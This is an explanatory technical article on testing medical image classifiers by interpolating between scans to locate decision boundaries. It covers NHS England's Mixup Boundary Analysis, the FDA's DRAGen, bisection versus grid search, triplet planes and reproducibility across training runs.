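# Probing the decision boundaries of medical image classifiers by interpolating between images

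## What a decision boundary is and why testers look for it

A medical image classifier is a program that assigns a medical image, such as a chest X-ray or a brain scan, to one of a fixed set of classes. In the simplest case there are two, "diseased" and "healthy". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers train a network by adjusting these values until its outputs match the labels on a set of example images. They then measure how often the classifier is right on images that weren't used in training. This accuracy is an average over one test set, and it gives little idea of where, among all the images the classifier might receive, its answer switches from one class to the other.

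A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its answer switches. Testers can search for it by making images that lie between real ones, such as by averaging a diseased scan with a healthy one, and recording the class that the classifier assigns to each. NHS England, which leads England's public health service, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, have both turned this idea into test methods. *MedISure* (Byfield, Poulett and colleagues, 2023) introduced NHS England's method, Mixup Boundary Analysis, which plots histograms of where the answer changes. *Decision region analysis for generalizability of artificial intelligence models* (Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) presented the FDA's method, DRAGen, which estimates what surrounds a group of patients in the space that the classifier divides into classes.

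### Images as points

A greyscale image is a list of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of graph paper, three fix a point in a room, and n numbers fix a point in a space of n dimensions. The usual formulas for distance, direction and midpoint still work in that space, even though nobody can picture it. Burgon and colleagues shrank their chest X-rays to 320 by 320 pixels, so each X-ray is a point with 102,400 coordinates.

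A classifier with two classes is a function f that takes such a point x and returns one number, the score, usually between 0 and 1. Higher scores go to images that resemble the diseased examples from training. A score is not yet an answer. The developer picks a threshold t, and the classifier outputs "diseased" when f(x) is at least t and "healthy" otherwise. The decision boundary is then the set of points where the score equals the threshold:

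B = { x : f(x) = t }

Some networks compute a score for each class and output the class with the highest score. For these networks, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) define the boundary between classes i and j as the set of images for which the two scores are equal, f_i(x) = f_j(x), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. If there are only two classes and their scores add up to 1, the boundary is where both scores are 0.5. They also point out that a classifier's boundaries describe it completely. Anyone who knew all the boundaries, and which class lay on each side, could predict the classifier's output for any image.

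Lowering the threshold enlarges the "diseased" region and moves the boundary towards the healthy images without any retraining, so a lopsided boundary may reflect only the choice of threshold. To rule this out, Burgon and colleagues set each threshold where false positives and false negatives were about equally frequent on a separate set of images. Even a well-chosen threshold is somewhat arbitrary in medicine, though, because disease tends to come in degrees. *Challenges for machine learning in clinical translation of big data imaging studies* (Dinsdale, Bluemke and colleagues, 2021) describes a continuum between classes, with training fixing where one class ends and the other begins. The exact position of that dividing point determines which label patients near it get.

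### Equal accuracy, different boundaries

Sensitivity, specificity and accuracy are the usual summary figures for a classifier, but they do not show where its decision boundary lies. Sensitivity is the share of diseased images that the classifier labels diseased, specificity is the share of healthy images that it labels healthy, and accuracy is the share of all images that it labels correctly.

In a simple example, a scanner produces images with only two pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, so every possible image is a point in a square. The test set holds five healthy scans, all with both pixels below 0.4, and five diseased scans. Four of the diseased scans have both pixels above 0.6, and one, an early case, has both below 0.4. Classifier A outputs "diseased" when the left pixel is brighter than 0.5, and classifier B does so when the right pixel is. Both miss the early case and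 get the other nine scans right, so they have the same sensitivity (80%), specificity (100%) and accuracy (90%). But A's decision boundary is a vertical line through the middle of the square and B's is a horizontal one, so the two classifiers give opposite answers over half of the square. None of the ten test scans falls in that half. For a scan with a bright left pixel and a dark right one, A will output "diseased" and B "healthy", and the test results give no reason to trust one over the other.

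Something similar happens with real medical images. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) took twenty combinations of medical dataset and network design and trained fifty networks for each, changing only the random starting values of the last layer. For all but two of the thousand networks, a statistical test found no significant difference in accuracy from the best network in the same group. The networks still gave different predictions for individual patients. With one design, the fifty networks did not all give the same prediction for 1.2% of blood cell images; with another, they did not for 50% of breast ultrasounds. Part of the apparent equality in accuracy comes from having too few images to detect a gap. In one of the breast ultrasound groups, accuracy varied by up to 16%, and the test still found no significant difference.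 A hospital comparing two products on a small test set would have the same difficulty detecting a difference in accuracy.

### Boundary testing in ordinary software

Software testers have long tested programs at the points where their behavior changes. A booking system with the rule "adult from 18" should treat customers aged 30 and 50 alike, so testing both ages adds little. Mistakes cluster around 18, where a programmer may type "greater than" instead of "at least" or get the number wrong by one. Testing at these points is called boundary value analysis. Hamburg and Roman (2025), in *Boundary Value Analysis According to the ISTQB® Foundation Level Syllabus*, describe the version that the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB) teaches.

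The tester divides the possible inputs into ranges whose values the program should treat alike, here 0 to 17 and 18 upwards. The smallest and largest values of each range are its boundary values: 0 and 17 for the first range, and 18 for the second, which has no largest value. The two-value version of the technique tests only these values. It exposes a program that requires an age greater than 18, because that program rejects an 18-year-old. The three-value version tests each boundary value and both its neighbours, which for 18 means testing 17, 18 and 19. Full coverage also requires 16, the lower neighbour of 17, as well as 0 and its only possible neighbour, 1. The additional tests catch more unusual errors, such as a program that accepts only customers aged exactly 18, which gives the right answer at 17 and 18 but fails at 19. In Hamburg and Roman's example, a minimum length for login names,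 two tests exposed eight of ten possible wrong comparisons, and the neighbouring values exposed the other two.

All of this relies on inputs that have an order and on ranges without gaps. If 18 and 60 both count as adult, so does every age between them. Images have no such order, and an image halfway between two scans that a classifier labels diseased may be labeled healthy. Hamburg and Roman therefore call the basic technique "not readily applicable" to inputs with many dimensions. The number of tests alone would make it impractical. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a function that adds two integers, where five test values for each integer make 25 tests. Five values for each pixel of a 320 by 320 X-ray would make 5 to the power of 102,400 tests, a number with more than 71,000 digits.

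A more basic difference is that the tester of the booking system knows the answer should change at 18, because the specification contains the number, whereas no specification lists the pixel values at which a scan of a healthy brain turns into a scan of a brain with a tumour. ISTQB's *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026) describes how requirements for AI systems often begin as vague goals, with the training data supplying the rest implicitly. Adam Byfield, who leads the NHS team behind Mixup Boundary Analysis, drew the same contrast in an interview for Qualitest's *Testing AI in the National Health Service (NHS)* (2025). He said that the classifier's boundary forms during training and that "we don't actually know where the boundary is". Unlike an ordinary tester, his team therefore finds the boundary first and then asks clinicians whether it is in the right place. Even then nobody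 can draw the boundary, but the team can produce a library of images and record which side each one fell on.

Trained classifiers normally lack a usable specification, and some ordinary programs do too. *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* (2020) proposes techniques for finding candidate boundaries when the specification is incomplete or missing.

### Why medical imaging

Medical test sets are small, partly because experts have to label the images and partly because some diseases have few patients. Dinsdale and colleagues point out that a widely used collection of brain tumour scans has 369 subjects available for training, while ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has 1,281,167 images. Byfield and colleagues tested their brain tumour classifier on 38 scans, 17 without a tumour and 21 with one. Their best version classified 37 of the 38 correctly, an accuracy of 97%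 with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 99.9%. The same scans make 357 pairs of one healthy and one diseased image, and a tester can generate as many in-between images from each pair as time allows. This is attractive because it gives testers many more images to work with, although they all derive from the same 38 scans.

FDA scientists note that the finite test set used to evaluate a device before it goes on sale often lacks some patient subgroups. Some groups were also rare in the public repository of chest X-rays that Burgon and colleagues used. Of its 11,514 eligible patients, 27 were American Indian or Alaska Native and 14 were Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander. When Burgon's team split the patients by sex, race, age group and COVID status, only forty subgroups had fifty or more members, and all forty consisted of Black or white patients.

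This becomes a safety problem when there is population shift, a difference between the patients developers used to build a classifier and the patients clinicians use it on. UK Biobank, a large British research collection, covers people from 45 to 85, and Dinsdale and colleagues warn that a model built on its scans is unlikely to work well for much younger patients. Changing the scanner or the way staff operate it can also alter images enough to make a model perform worse. Testers cannot measure the error rate for a kind of patient missing from their test set. According to its entry in the FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices*, DRAGen is meant to indicate whether a classifier is more likely to make false positives or false negatives on such patients, which is a more modest aim than estimating how many mistakes it will make.

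An outside tester also sees only what the manufacturer discloses, which may be just the predicted label. Scans with scores of 0.51 and 0.99 then both come back as "diseased", and the tester can't tell from the output which was the close call. Blending partly solves this problem. If mixing in a little of a healthy scan is enough to change the label, the original was close to the boundary, at least in the direction of that healthy scan. Byfield and colleagues see a main advantage of their method in its needing neither the scores nor the inner workings of the network.

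### Mixup, realistic images and adversarial examples

The formula for blending comes from a training method. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, proposed training networks on weighted averages of pairs of images, with the same weights applied to the labels:

blended image = α × image 1 + (1 − α) × image 2

blended label = α × label 1 + (1 − α) × label 2

Here α is the mixing weight, the first image's share of the blend. (Zhang and colleagues call this share λ and use α for a parameter that controls how the random shares are distributed between 0 and 1.) If diseased counts as 1 and healthy as 0, a blend of 70% diseased scan and 30% healthy scan gets the label 0.7. The aim was to make the network's output change gradually between training examples. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, mixup lowered one network's error rate from 5.6% to 4.2%.

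Zhang and colleagues also tested networks on blends. They ran blended images through networks trained with and without mixup and counted a miss whenever the predicted class matched neither source image. The network trained with mixup had fewer misses. Testers of medical classifiers blend the images but not the labels, since, as Burgon and colleagues observe, nobody can determine the true class of an image that belongs to no patient. Testing leaves the classifier unchanged, whereas training with mixup can change it. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) proves, for a simple two-parameter model, that mixup can lead to a different solution from ordinary training. It is therefore worth asking a manufacturer whether it used mixup, which would mean the classifier had already been trained on blends.

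With the two-pixel scanner, a tester can blend a healthy scan with brightness values 0.3 and 0.3 and a diseased one with values 0.9 and 0.7, increasing the diseased scan's share step by step. Classifier A switches to "diseased" once that share passes one third, and classifier B once it passes one half. The blends reveal a difference between the classifiers that the test set did not, but they do not show which one is better for patients.

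A blend of two real scans may not be realistic enough to be a useful test. Nearly all points in the space of possible images look like random static, and realistic images occupy only a small part of it, which researchers call the data manifold. Burgon and colleagues expect a network's outputs to follow an orderly pattern near the manifold and to lack structure further away, so tests on images far from it would reveal little about patients. A blend of two chest X-rays is not realistic, because one rib cage shows through the other, but it is much closer to a realistic image than static is. They argue that blends stay near the manifold because the source images are real, but it is hard to establish how near, because they know of no reliable way to measure distance in this space.

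Whether a change to an image alters the classifier's answer depends on the direction of the change as much as its size. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, in a direction calculated to change the answer. Paiton and colleagues looked for such directions around 100 photographs from CIFAR-10, each at right angles to all the previous ones. For a network with ordinary training, the alterations became visible only beyond about the fiftieth direction. Blending moves a scan towards another patient's scan, which is seldom the shortest way to the boundary. A classifier may keep its answer until the blend is half healthy scan, yet change it after an invisible alteration in some other direction.

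## How images are interpolated and the change of answer is located

The easiest place to look for a decision boundary is on the straight line between two images that a classifier puts in different classes. With x₀ as the first image and x₁ as the second, the blending formula from mixup becomes

x(α) = αx₀ + (1 − α)x₁

The formula applies to each pixel separately. If a pixel has brightness 0.2 in x₀ and 0.6 in x₁, its brightness in the blend with α = 0.75 is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3. The blend equals x₁ when α is 0 and x₀ when α is 1. In the examples below, x₀ is a healthy scan and x₁ a diseased one, so raising α increases the healthy scan's share.

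### From a pair of scans to a crossing point

A tester picks one healthy and one diseased scan from the test set, blends them at a series of mixing weights, runs every blend through the classifier and records the label. If two neighbouring blends get different labels, the boundary lies between them, and the tester takes the midpoint of their mixing weights as the crossing point.

Byfield and colleagues made 60 blends for each pair, or 21,420 for their 357 pairs, and collected the crossing points in histograms. They divided the range from 0 to 1 into 60 equal bins and drew one random mixing weight from each. Neighbouring weights can therefore be up to 1/30 apart, so a crossing point can be off by up to 1/60, twice the maximum error with equal spacing.

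The tester also needs the classifier's labels for the two original scans. If the labels differ, the line between the scans crosses the boundary an odd number of times, ignoring points where it only touches the boundary. If the classifier has mislabeled one scan, both may have the same label, in which case the number of crossings is even and may be zero.

A crossing point is a relative position, which the tester can convert into a distance. The boundary lies (1 − α*) × ‖x₁ − x₀‖ from x₀ along the line, where α* is the crossing point and ‖x₁ − x₀‖ is the distance between the scans. With α* = 0.75, that is 2.5 units for scans 10 units apart and 10 units for scans 40 units apart. The boundary may be closer in another direction, because the line can meet it at a slant. *Persistent Classification* (2024) describes how to measure this slant. The method locates a boundary point on the line, scatters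 5,000 points very close to it, finds the boundary near each of them and calculates the boundary's tilt from the results. The measurements suggest that a slanted boundary may be associated with vulnerability to adversarial examples.

### The linear case

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. Call the total g(x), and let the classifier answer "diseased" when g(x) is above zero and "healthy" otherwise. The score of a blend is then the same blend of the two scores:

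g(x(α)) = αg(x₀) + (1 − α)g(x₁)

The answer changes where this equals zero. Solving for α gives the crossing point:

α* = g(x₁) / (g(x₁) − g(x₀))

Suppose the diseased scan has a score of 3 and the healthy scan a score of −1. The crossing point is then 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. The classifier labels the blend "diseased" until the healthy scan makes up three quarters of it, so the boundary lies nearer the healthy scan.

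The crossing point of a linear classifier depends only on the ratio of the two scores, so scores of 300 and −100 give the same crossing point as 0.03 and −0.01. Since each score is proportional to the scan's distance from the boundary, a crossing point of 0.75 means that the diseased scan is three times as far from the boundary as the healthy one, but it doesn't show whether either distance is large. A tester who can read the scores could calculate every crossing point without blending any images. Using more pairs would not help much. If Byfield's classifier had been linear, the scores of the 38 scans would have determined all 357 crossing points.

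Neural networks usually have curved boundaries, so the crossing point depends on how the score changes between the scans and can't be calculated from the scores at the two ends alone. A network could score the same two scans 3 and −1 and change its answer at 0.5.

A tester who sees only labels can detect a curved boundary using two healthy and two diseased scans. For each of the four possible pairs, the tester finds the crossing point α* and calculates α* divided by 1 − α*. If the boundary is flat, this ratio equals the diseased scan's distance from the boundary divided by the healthy scan's, so any three of the ratios determine the fourth. For example, suppose the first diseased scan crosses at 0.75 with the first healthy scan and at 0.5 with the second, and the second diseased scan crosses at 0.5 with the first healthy scan. With a flat boundary, the remaining pair would cross at 0.25,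 so a clearly different value means that the boundary is curved.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, tested for flatness in another way. They trained a 12-layer network to tell ships from planes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and computed points on its decision boundary. They then followed the class scores along straight lines between these points. Both scores would have stayed at 0.5 if the boundary were flat, but they moved well away from 0.5.

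Paiton and colleagues found that the decision boundary had lower average curvature at points between two test photographs than at points between a photograph and its adversarial version. If medical classifiers behave similarly, the linear formula should be a better approximation between two patients' scans than near an adversarial example.

### Even grids and bisection

Bisection needs fewer queries than a grid of 60 blends, most of which are far from the boundary. It starts with two ends that have different labels, queries the blend halfway between them, keeps the half whose ends still have different labels, and repeats. Each query halves the interval, so six queries narrow it to 1/64 of the line, about the precision of 60 evenly spaced blends.

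If the only crossing is at 0.70, the search goes as follows:

| Query | Mixing weight | Label | Interval that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | diseased | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | healthy | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | diseased | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.6875 | diseased | 0.6875 to 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.71875 | healthy | 0.6875 to 0.71875 |
| 6 | 0.703125 | healthy | 0.6875 to 0.703125 |

For 357 pairs, bisection would take 2,142 queries, plus one for each original scan, instead of the 21,420 needed for a grid. The difference grows with the precision required. Sixteen bisection queries per pair narrow the interval to 1/65,536 of its original length, while a grid would need more than 65,000 blends per pair to reach the same precision.

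### Lines with several crossings

Bisection finds one crossing and stops there. This is a problem when the score crosses the threshold more than once, as in this made-up example:

g(x(α)) = −50(α − 0.2)(α − 0.4)(α − 0.7)

The score is 2.8 at the diseased scan, falls below zero at 0.2, rises above it at 0.4, falls below it again at 0.7, and is −7.2 at the healthy scan. In the drawing, D stands for "diseased" and H for "healthy". The arrows mark the two ends and the six blends that bisection queries.

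```
α          0         0.2       0.4            0.7        1
label      DDDDDDDDDDHHHHHHHHHHDDDDDDDDDDDDDDDHHHHHHHHHHHHHHH
bisection  ^                        ^     ^  ^^^ ^          ^
```

The classifier labels the first query, at 0.5, "diseased", so the search discards everything below 0.5, including two crossings. The remaining queries are the same as in the table above and get the same labels. A tester could not tell from the search results whether this line had three crossings or only the one at 0.70. An even grid of 60 blends finds all three crossings, since about 12 of the blends fall in the "healthy" stretch between 0.2 and 0.4. The tester would then see that the classifier labels a blend with 30% healthy scan "healthy" but one with 60% "diseased", which is hard to justify medically.

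A compromise is to query a coarse grid first and then bisect each interval whose ends get different answers. Nine evenly spaced blends are enough to separate the three crossings here. Three more queries per crossing locate each one to within 1/80, for a total of 18 queries.

Any grid can miss a stretch narrower than its spacing. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary calculate how fine the grid must be from the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the score can change with distance. If the score can change by at most 10 per unit of mixing weight, a blend whose score is 0.5 above the threshold cannot have a crossing within 0.05 of its mixing weight. This method requires the scores, as well as the network's weights to calculate the limit. An outside tester who sees only labels can only refine the grid until no new crossings appear.

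Multiple crossings seem to be the exception. In Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's network, most lines between images crossed the boundary once, with both images far from it. They chose the unusual lines by hand, so their plots do not show how common these are, but they report that multiple crossings were more frequent among test images than among training images. Of the lines between all pairs of correctly classified ships in the test set, 11% left the "ship" class along the way. Bisection cannot start on such a line because both ends have the same label, but a grid of points along it can reveal the change.

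### Planes through three images

A third image extends the line to a plane. If the images are x₁, x₂ and x₃, every point on the plane has the form

x₁ + a(x₂ − x₁) + b(x₃ − x₁)

This equals (1 − a − b)x₁ + ax₂ + bx₃, so a and b are the weights of the second and third images, and the first gets the remaining weight. Setting b to 0 gives the line through x₁ and x₂.

When a and b are both at least 0 and add up to no more than 1, the point lies inside the triangle whose corners are the three images, and the blend is a true weighted average. Outside the triangle, at least one share is negative, so the formula subtracts part of an image. At a = b = 1, for example, the blend is x₂ + x₃ − x₁, so a pixel with brightness 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 in the three images would have brightness 1.6, above the maximum of 1. Sampling only the triangle avoids this. To sample it evenly, one can draw a and b at random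 between 0 and 1 and replace them with 1 − a and 1 − b whenever they add up to more than 1.

The triplet plane used in this kind of testing comes from *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (2022), in which Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues sampled a rectangle around the triangle formed by three images, x₁, x₂ and x₃. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues explain how to construct the rectangle in *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?* (2024). One side runs along the line through x₁ and x₂ and is just long enough to cover all three images, and the other side reaches as far as x₃. The triangle fills at most half of this rectangle. Somepalli's team also extended the rectangle by 10% at each end in both directions, which reduced the triangle's maximum share to about 35%. Most of their sampled points were therefore not averages of the three images.

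The FDA's DRAGen method blends scans in groups of three. Its software also samples a rectangle by default, according to *Data Input*, a documentation page from the FDA's division for imaging, diagnostics and software reliability (DIDSR). A separate setting extends the rectangle beyond the three scans. These choices can affect the share of a plane that belongs to each class, so a tester who reports that share should also report the shape of the sampled area.

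Many networks don't require sampling. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) calculates the exact boundary for networks built from piecewise linear operations, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. These operations divide the input space into small regions, and the score is linear within each one, so any boundary there is a straight line on a plane. The program finds all the regions on a chosen plane and calculates the boundary from them. It needs the network's weights, and it took about seven minutes to find 1,000 regions for a network with 138 million weights.

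### Real images and random pixels

Somepalli and colleagues ran their planes through real photographs because they expected planes through random images to show very little. They support this with a lemma about a network f that takes n pixels, each between 0 and 1, and returns a score between 0 and 1. The lemma assumes that the score changes smoothly:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ (L/√n) × ‖x − y‖

Here ‖x − y‖/√n is the root-mean-square difference in brightness between the two images, a kind of average over the pixels. L limits how much the score can change for a given difference. Let m be the network's median score over all possible images. For an image of uniformly random pixels, the score is within t of m with probability at least

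1 − L × exp(−2πnt²/L²) / (πt√n)

The proof begins with the set of images that score m or less, which fills at least half of the space. In high dimensions, enlarging such a set by a small distance makes it cover nearly the whole space. Because the score is smooth, it exceeds m by at most t in the added part. The same argument applied to images that score m or more gives the lower limit.

For a 320 by 320 X-ray with L = 10, the chance that a random image's score differs from the median by more than t = 0.05 is at most about 2 in 100 million. But if an invisible alteration with a root-mean-square size of 0.005 can move a network's score from near 0 to near 1, L must be close to 200 or higher. The lower limit on the probability that a score is within t of the median is then below zero, so the lemma guarantees nothing. Many ordinary networks are vulnerable to alterations of about this kind, so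 the experiments are better evidence than the lemma.

Somepalli's team drew planes through images of random pixels and through CIFAR-10 photographs with their pixels shuffled. Most of these planes showed large, uniform regions, while planes through real photographs had far more structure. One network, DenseNet-121, classified all the random-pixel images as "bird".

### Agreement between training runs

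Somepalli and colleagues tested whether a network trained twice learns the same boundaries. They trained networks repeatedly on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights and compared their answers on triplet planes. Their reproducibility score is the share of sampled points to which two networks assign the same class, averaged over 500 triplets with 2,500 points each. They call it "intersection over union", but the formula divides by the number of points, so it is a simple percentage of agreement.

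They compared convolutional networks, which detect small patterns wherever they occur in an image, with a fully connected network, a vision transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer. ViT and MLP-Mixer divide an image into patches and combine information across them. The convolutional networks were DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, VGG-19 and three versions of WideResNet, and they all had similar decision regions. The other three networks had regions that differed from these and from one another, and the fully connected network had the most fragmented regions.

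The supplement to *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* compares agreement on planes with agreement on test photographs, including photographs that were, for example, cropped, rotated or blurred. The figures below come from three training runs for each network.

| Network | Test photographs | Altered test photographs | Points on triplet planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-30 | 96.2% | 84.8% | 86.6% |
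| ResNet-18 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 83.7% |
| ViT | 86.9% | 78.4% | 75.1% |
| MLP-Mixer | 82.6% | 69.9% | 66.5% |

Two ResNet-18 networks that agree on 96% of test photographs agree on only 84% of the points on planes between and around training photographs, so the planes reveal differences that an ordinary test set mostly misses. However, altered photographs reveal about as many, and all three measures rank the networks in the same order. Blending therefore seems to add little to a test with altered photographs, which are also more realistic, when the goal is to rank networks by how consistently they train.

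Accuracy does not fully explain the ranking. ViT's boundaries were more reproducible than MLP-Mixer's, although ViT classified 75.5% of test photographs correctly and MLP-Mixer 82.0%. Training with sharpness-aware minimization, which favors solutions that tolerate small changes to the weights, raised reproducibility for all four networks tested, though for ViT only from 75.13% to 75.19%. The paper also concludes that standard gradient descent gives more reproducible boundaries than Adam, another training algorithm. Its figures support this for ResNet-18 and ViT, but Adam scored slightly higher for VGG-19 and MLP-Mixer.

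The evidence on mixup training is similarly unclear. A ResNet-18 trained with mixup agreed with one trained without it on 77% of points, less than the 84% agreement between two ordinary runs. For ViT, agreement was 81%, more than the 75% between two ordinary runs.

Burgon and colleagues cite the consistency of ResNet-18 as background to their use of it for chest X-rays, and they averaged 20 networks to steady the results further. The 84% figure comes from small colour photographs in ten classes, so it may not hold for X-rays. Matching the networks' starting weights more closely might not remove the disagreement. *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025) reports that as the starting weights of two networks were matched ever more closely, their disagreement stopped falling at about 2.9% of predictions.

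### Fragmented regions near the fitting threshold

Somepalli and colleagues also used these planes to find a link between the size of a network and the shape of its decision regions. They varied the width of ResNet-18 (the number of pattern detectors in each layer) from k = 1 to the standard k = 64. They trained one set of networks on correct labels and another on data with 20% of the labels replaced by random wrong ones. For each network, they counted the connected regions on a plane and averaged the count over 1,000 triplets.

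With wrong labels in the training data, the count and the test error both rose to a peak near k = 10, sharply in the case of the count, and fell again in wider networks. This rise and second fall in error, known as double descent, occurs around the width at which a network becomes just large enough to fit its training data. Near k = 10 the planes broke up into many small patches, whose locations changed when networks were trained from different starting weights or with the training data in a different order. With correct labels there was only a small peak, near k = 7.

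The peak in fragmentation matches the fitting threshold only approximately. According to the supplement, networks trained on correct labels began to fit all their training data at k = 10, slightly after their peak in fragmentation. When some labels were wrong, networks at k = 10 fitted most of the correctly labeled images but missed some of the mislabeled ones, and the training error reached zero only at much larger widths.

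The patches have two possible explanations. A network that fits a mislabeled image must put at least a small region of the wrong class around it, and those regions could account for the extra errors. Alternatively, the boundary could be oscillating more than fitting the data requires. To decide between these explanations, Somepalli's team used bisection to measure how far images were from the boundary in random directions. Beyond k = 10, these distances grew, even around the mislabeled images, while test error fell. If the regions around mislabeled images had been the main cause, test error should have risen as they grew. The team therefore attributed most of the peak in test error to unnecessary oscillation.

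Mouton and colleagues confirmed the main result with a different design. They trained four-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the labels randomly reassigned in one set, and counted regions on 500 planes, each drawn through three images of the same class. Fragmentation again followed test error and peaked near the fitting threshold. They found the same pattern when they drew the planes through the network's internal representations of the images, with fewer fragments in deeper layers. Large weights did not explain the effect, and its cause remains unknown.

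Regions that look separate on a plane may be connected in the full space. A flat slice through a horseshoe can show two separate patches of metal, although the horseshoe is one piece. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, studied six classifiers trained on ImageNet. For each classifier, they took 1,000 sets of four images with the same predicted class and checked weighted averages of the four. The checked averages all stayed in the class for only 6.5% to 41.5% of the sets, depending on the classifier. The researchers then joined the four images into a loop that stayed within the class and, for all 6,000 sets, managed to fill the loop with a surface that could bend around other classes.

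They checked the surfaces only at sampled points, with a resolution of half a grey level per pixel, and the images on a bent surface may not be realistic. Even so, the result means that a patch that looks isolated in a fragmented plane may belong to the same region as the rest of its class. The number of patches measures how often the boundary cuts through that plane.

### How little of the space a plane shows

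A plane through three 320 by 320 X-rays has two dimensions, while the space of all such images has 102,400, one for each pixel. If a change to an X-ray has a random direction, on average only 1/51,200 of its squared length lies within the plane.

The linear classifier shows what this means for a test. Take any pattern of pixel weights c that is at right angles to both x₂ − x₁ and x₃ − x₁, and define a second classifier with the score

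g′(x) = g(x) + c · (x − x₁)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists pixel by pixel and adding up the results. The added term is zero everywhere on the plane, so the two classifiers give identical answers for every blend of the three images. Away from the plane they can differ as much as one likes, because c can be as large as one likes. No number of extra points on the plane would tell them apart.

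Blending more pairs and triplets helps only up to a limit, because all blends of 38 scans lie in a flat space of at most 37 dimensions. To reach images outside that space, a tester needs scans from more patients or another way of making images, such as a generative model (a network trained to produce new images).

Planes through real scans are still better than random planes because they follow directions in which patients differ, but they are unlikely to contain the adversarial directions. Paiton and colleagues combined up to 50 of the adversarial directions around each CIFAR-10 photograph into one space and used bisection to find the boundary along 100 random directions within it. As they added dimensions, the distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly, so the boundary was close in a large, continuous set of directions. Even 50 dimensions are a small fraction of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10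 photograph.

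## Mixup Boundary Analysis: histograms of where the answer changes

One crossing point describes a classifier's behavior only between two particular scans, so to describe the classifier as a whole, Byfield and colleagues collect the crossing points from every pair of a healthy and a diseased scan and look at how they spread between 0 and 1. Their method, Mixup Boundary Analysis (MUBA), came out of work by NHS England with Birmingham City University and two other universities. They presented it in May 2024 at ISBI, a biomedical imaging conference in Athens.

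### The two histograms

MUBA makes N blends for each pair of scans, one from each of N equal bins of mixing weights. With n scans in one class and m in the other, this gives N × n × m blends. Byfield's team calls the histogram of all the crossing points the boundary distribution curve. A second histogram, the error distribution curve, counts the wrong answers at each mixing weight. Both histograms require only the predicted labels.

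Counting wrong answers requires a correct label for every blend, but Byfield and colleagues give no rule for setting it. Their formula mixes the labels along with the images, as mixup does, but the classifier cannot answer with a label such as 0.3. They probably rounded each label to the class with the larger share, because they describe one group of errors as images that were mostly "without tumour" but that the classifier labelled "tumour". Anyone repeating the analysis should take the rule from the team's public code, since the error curve depends on it.

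If the larger share does decide, most of the error curve follows from the boundary curve. Take a pair whose two scans the classifier labels correctly, with a single crossing at a healthy share of 0.4. The classifier answers "diseased" below 0.4 and "healthy" above it, whereas the rule demands "diseased" all the way to 0.5. The errors are therefore the blends between 0.4 and 0.5. For any such pair, they fill the gap between the crossing point α* and the middle. Adding up the pairs gives

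errors at α = number of pairs with α* < α, when α is below 0.5

errors at α = number of pairs with α* > α, when α is above 0.5

Both numbers grow towards the middle, so the error curve rises towards 0.5 for almost any classifier. Byfield's team reports such a peak for their best model, but the labeling rule produces it, so it isn't evidence that the model is sound. The curve's lopsidedness isn't independent evidence either, because the share of all blends that are errors left of the middle, minus the share that are errors right of it, equals 0.5 minus the average crossing point.

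The error curve does add information when the classifier mislabels an original scan. If it misses a tumour, for example, it gives that scan the same label as any healthy scan, so there may be no crossing between them and the pair is then missing from the boundary curve. The pair still adds errors to the error curve wherever the tumour scan makes up more than half of the mixture. Errors near the ends of the range therefore suggest mislabeled originals, although the ordinary accuracy test already reveals these.

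### The brain tumour experiment

The main experiment used a public collection of 253 brain scans, 98 without a tumour and 155 with one. Byfield and colleagues started from ResNet152V2, a large network already trained on ImageNet photographs, and added four layers. They used 70% of the scans for training, 15% for choosing the best version and 15% for testing. They balanced the classes by adding flipped and rotated copies of scans from the smaller class. They trained for up to 60 passes through the data, then for up to 60 more at a tenth of the learning rate, this time also adjusting the last 100 layers of the network.

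The team compared its best model, which was 97% accurate on the 38 test scans, with a weaker model that was 71% accurate (27 of 38).

MUBA's definition uses blends of training images, but this analysis used test images. Test images are the better choice because training fits the boundary to the training images, so blends of those images would test the boundary where it was fitted most directly. Outside testers also rarely have access to the training images.

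The 97% looks high beside later results on what appears to be the same collection. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) trained six networks on a set of 253 brain scans, holding out 76 for testing. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, ranged from 65% to 84%. On the test scans of a much larger collection, the networks' mean balanced accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.3%. Every network received the same short training, so a more carefully trained one could well do better. Still, the gap is a reason to treat Byfield's best model as a demonstration of the method and not as a reliable tumour detector.

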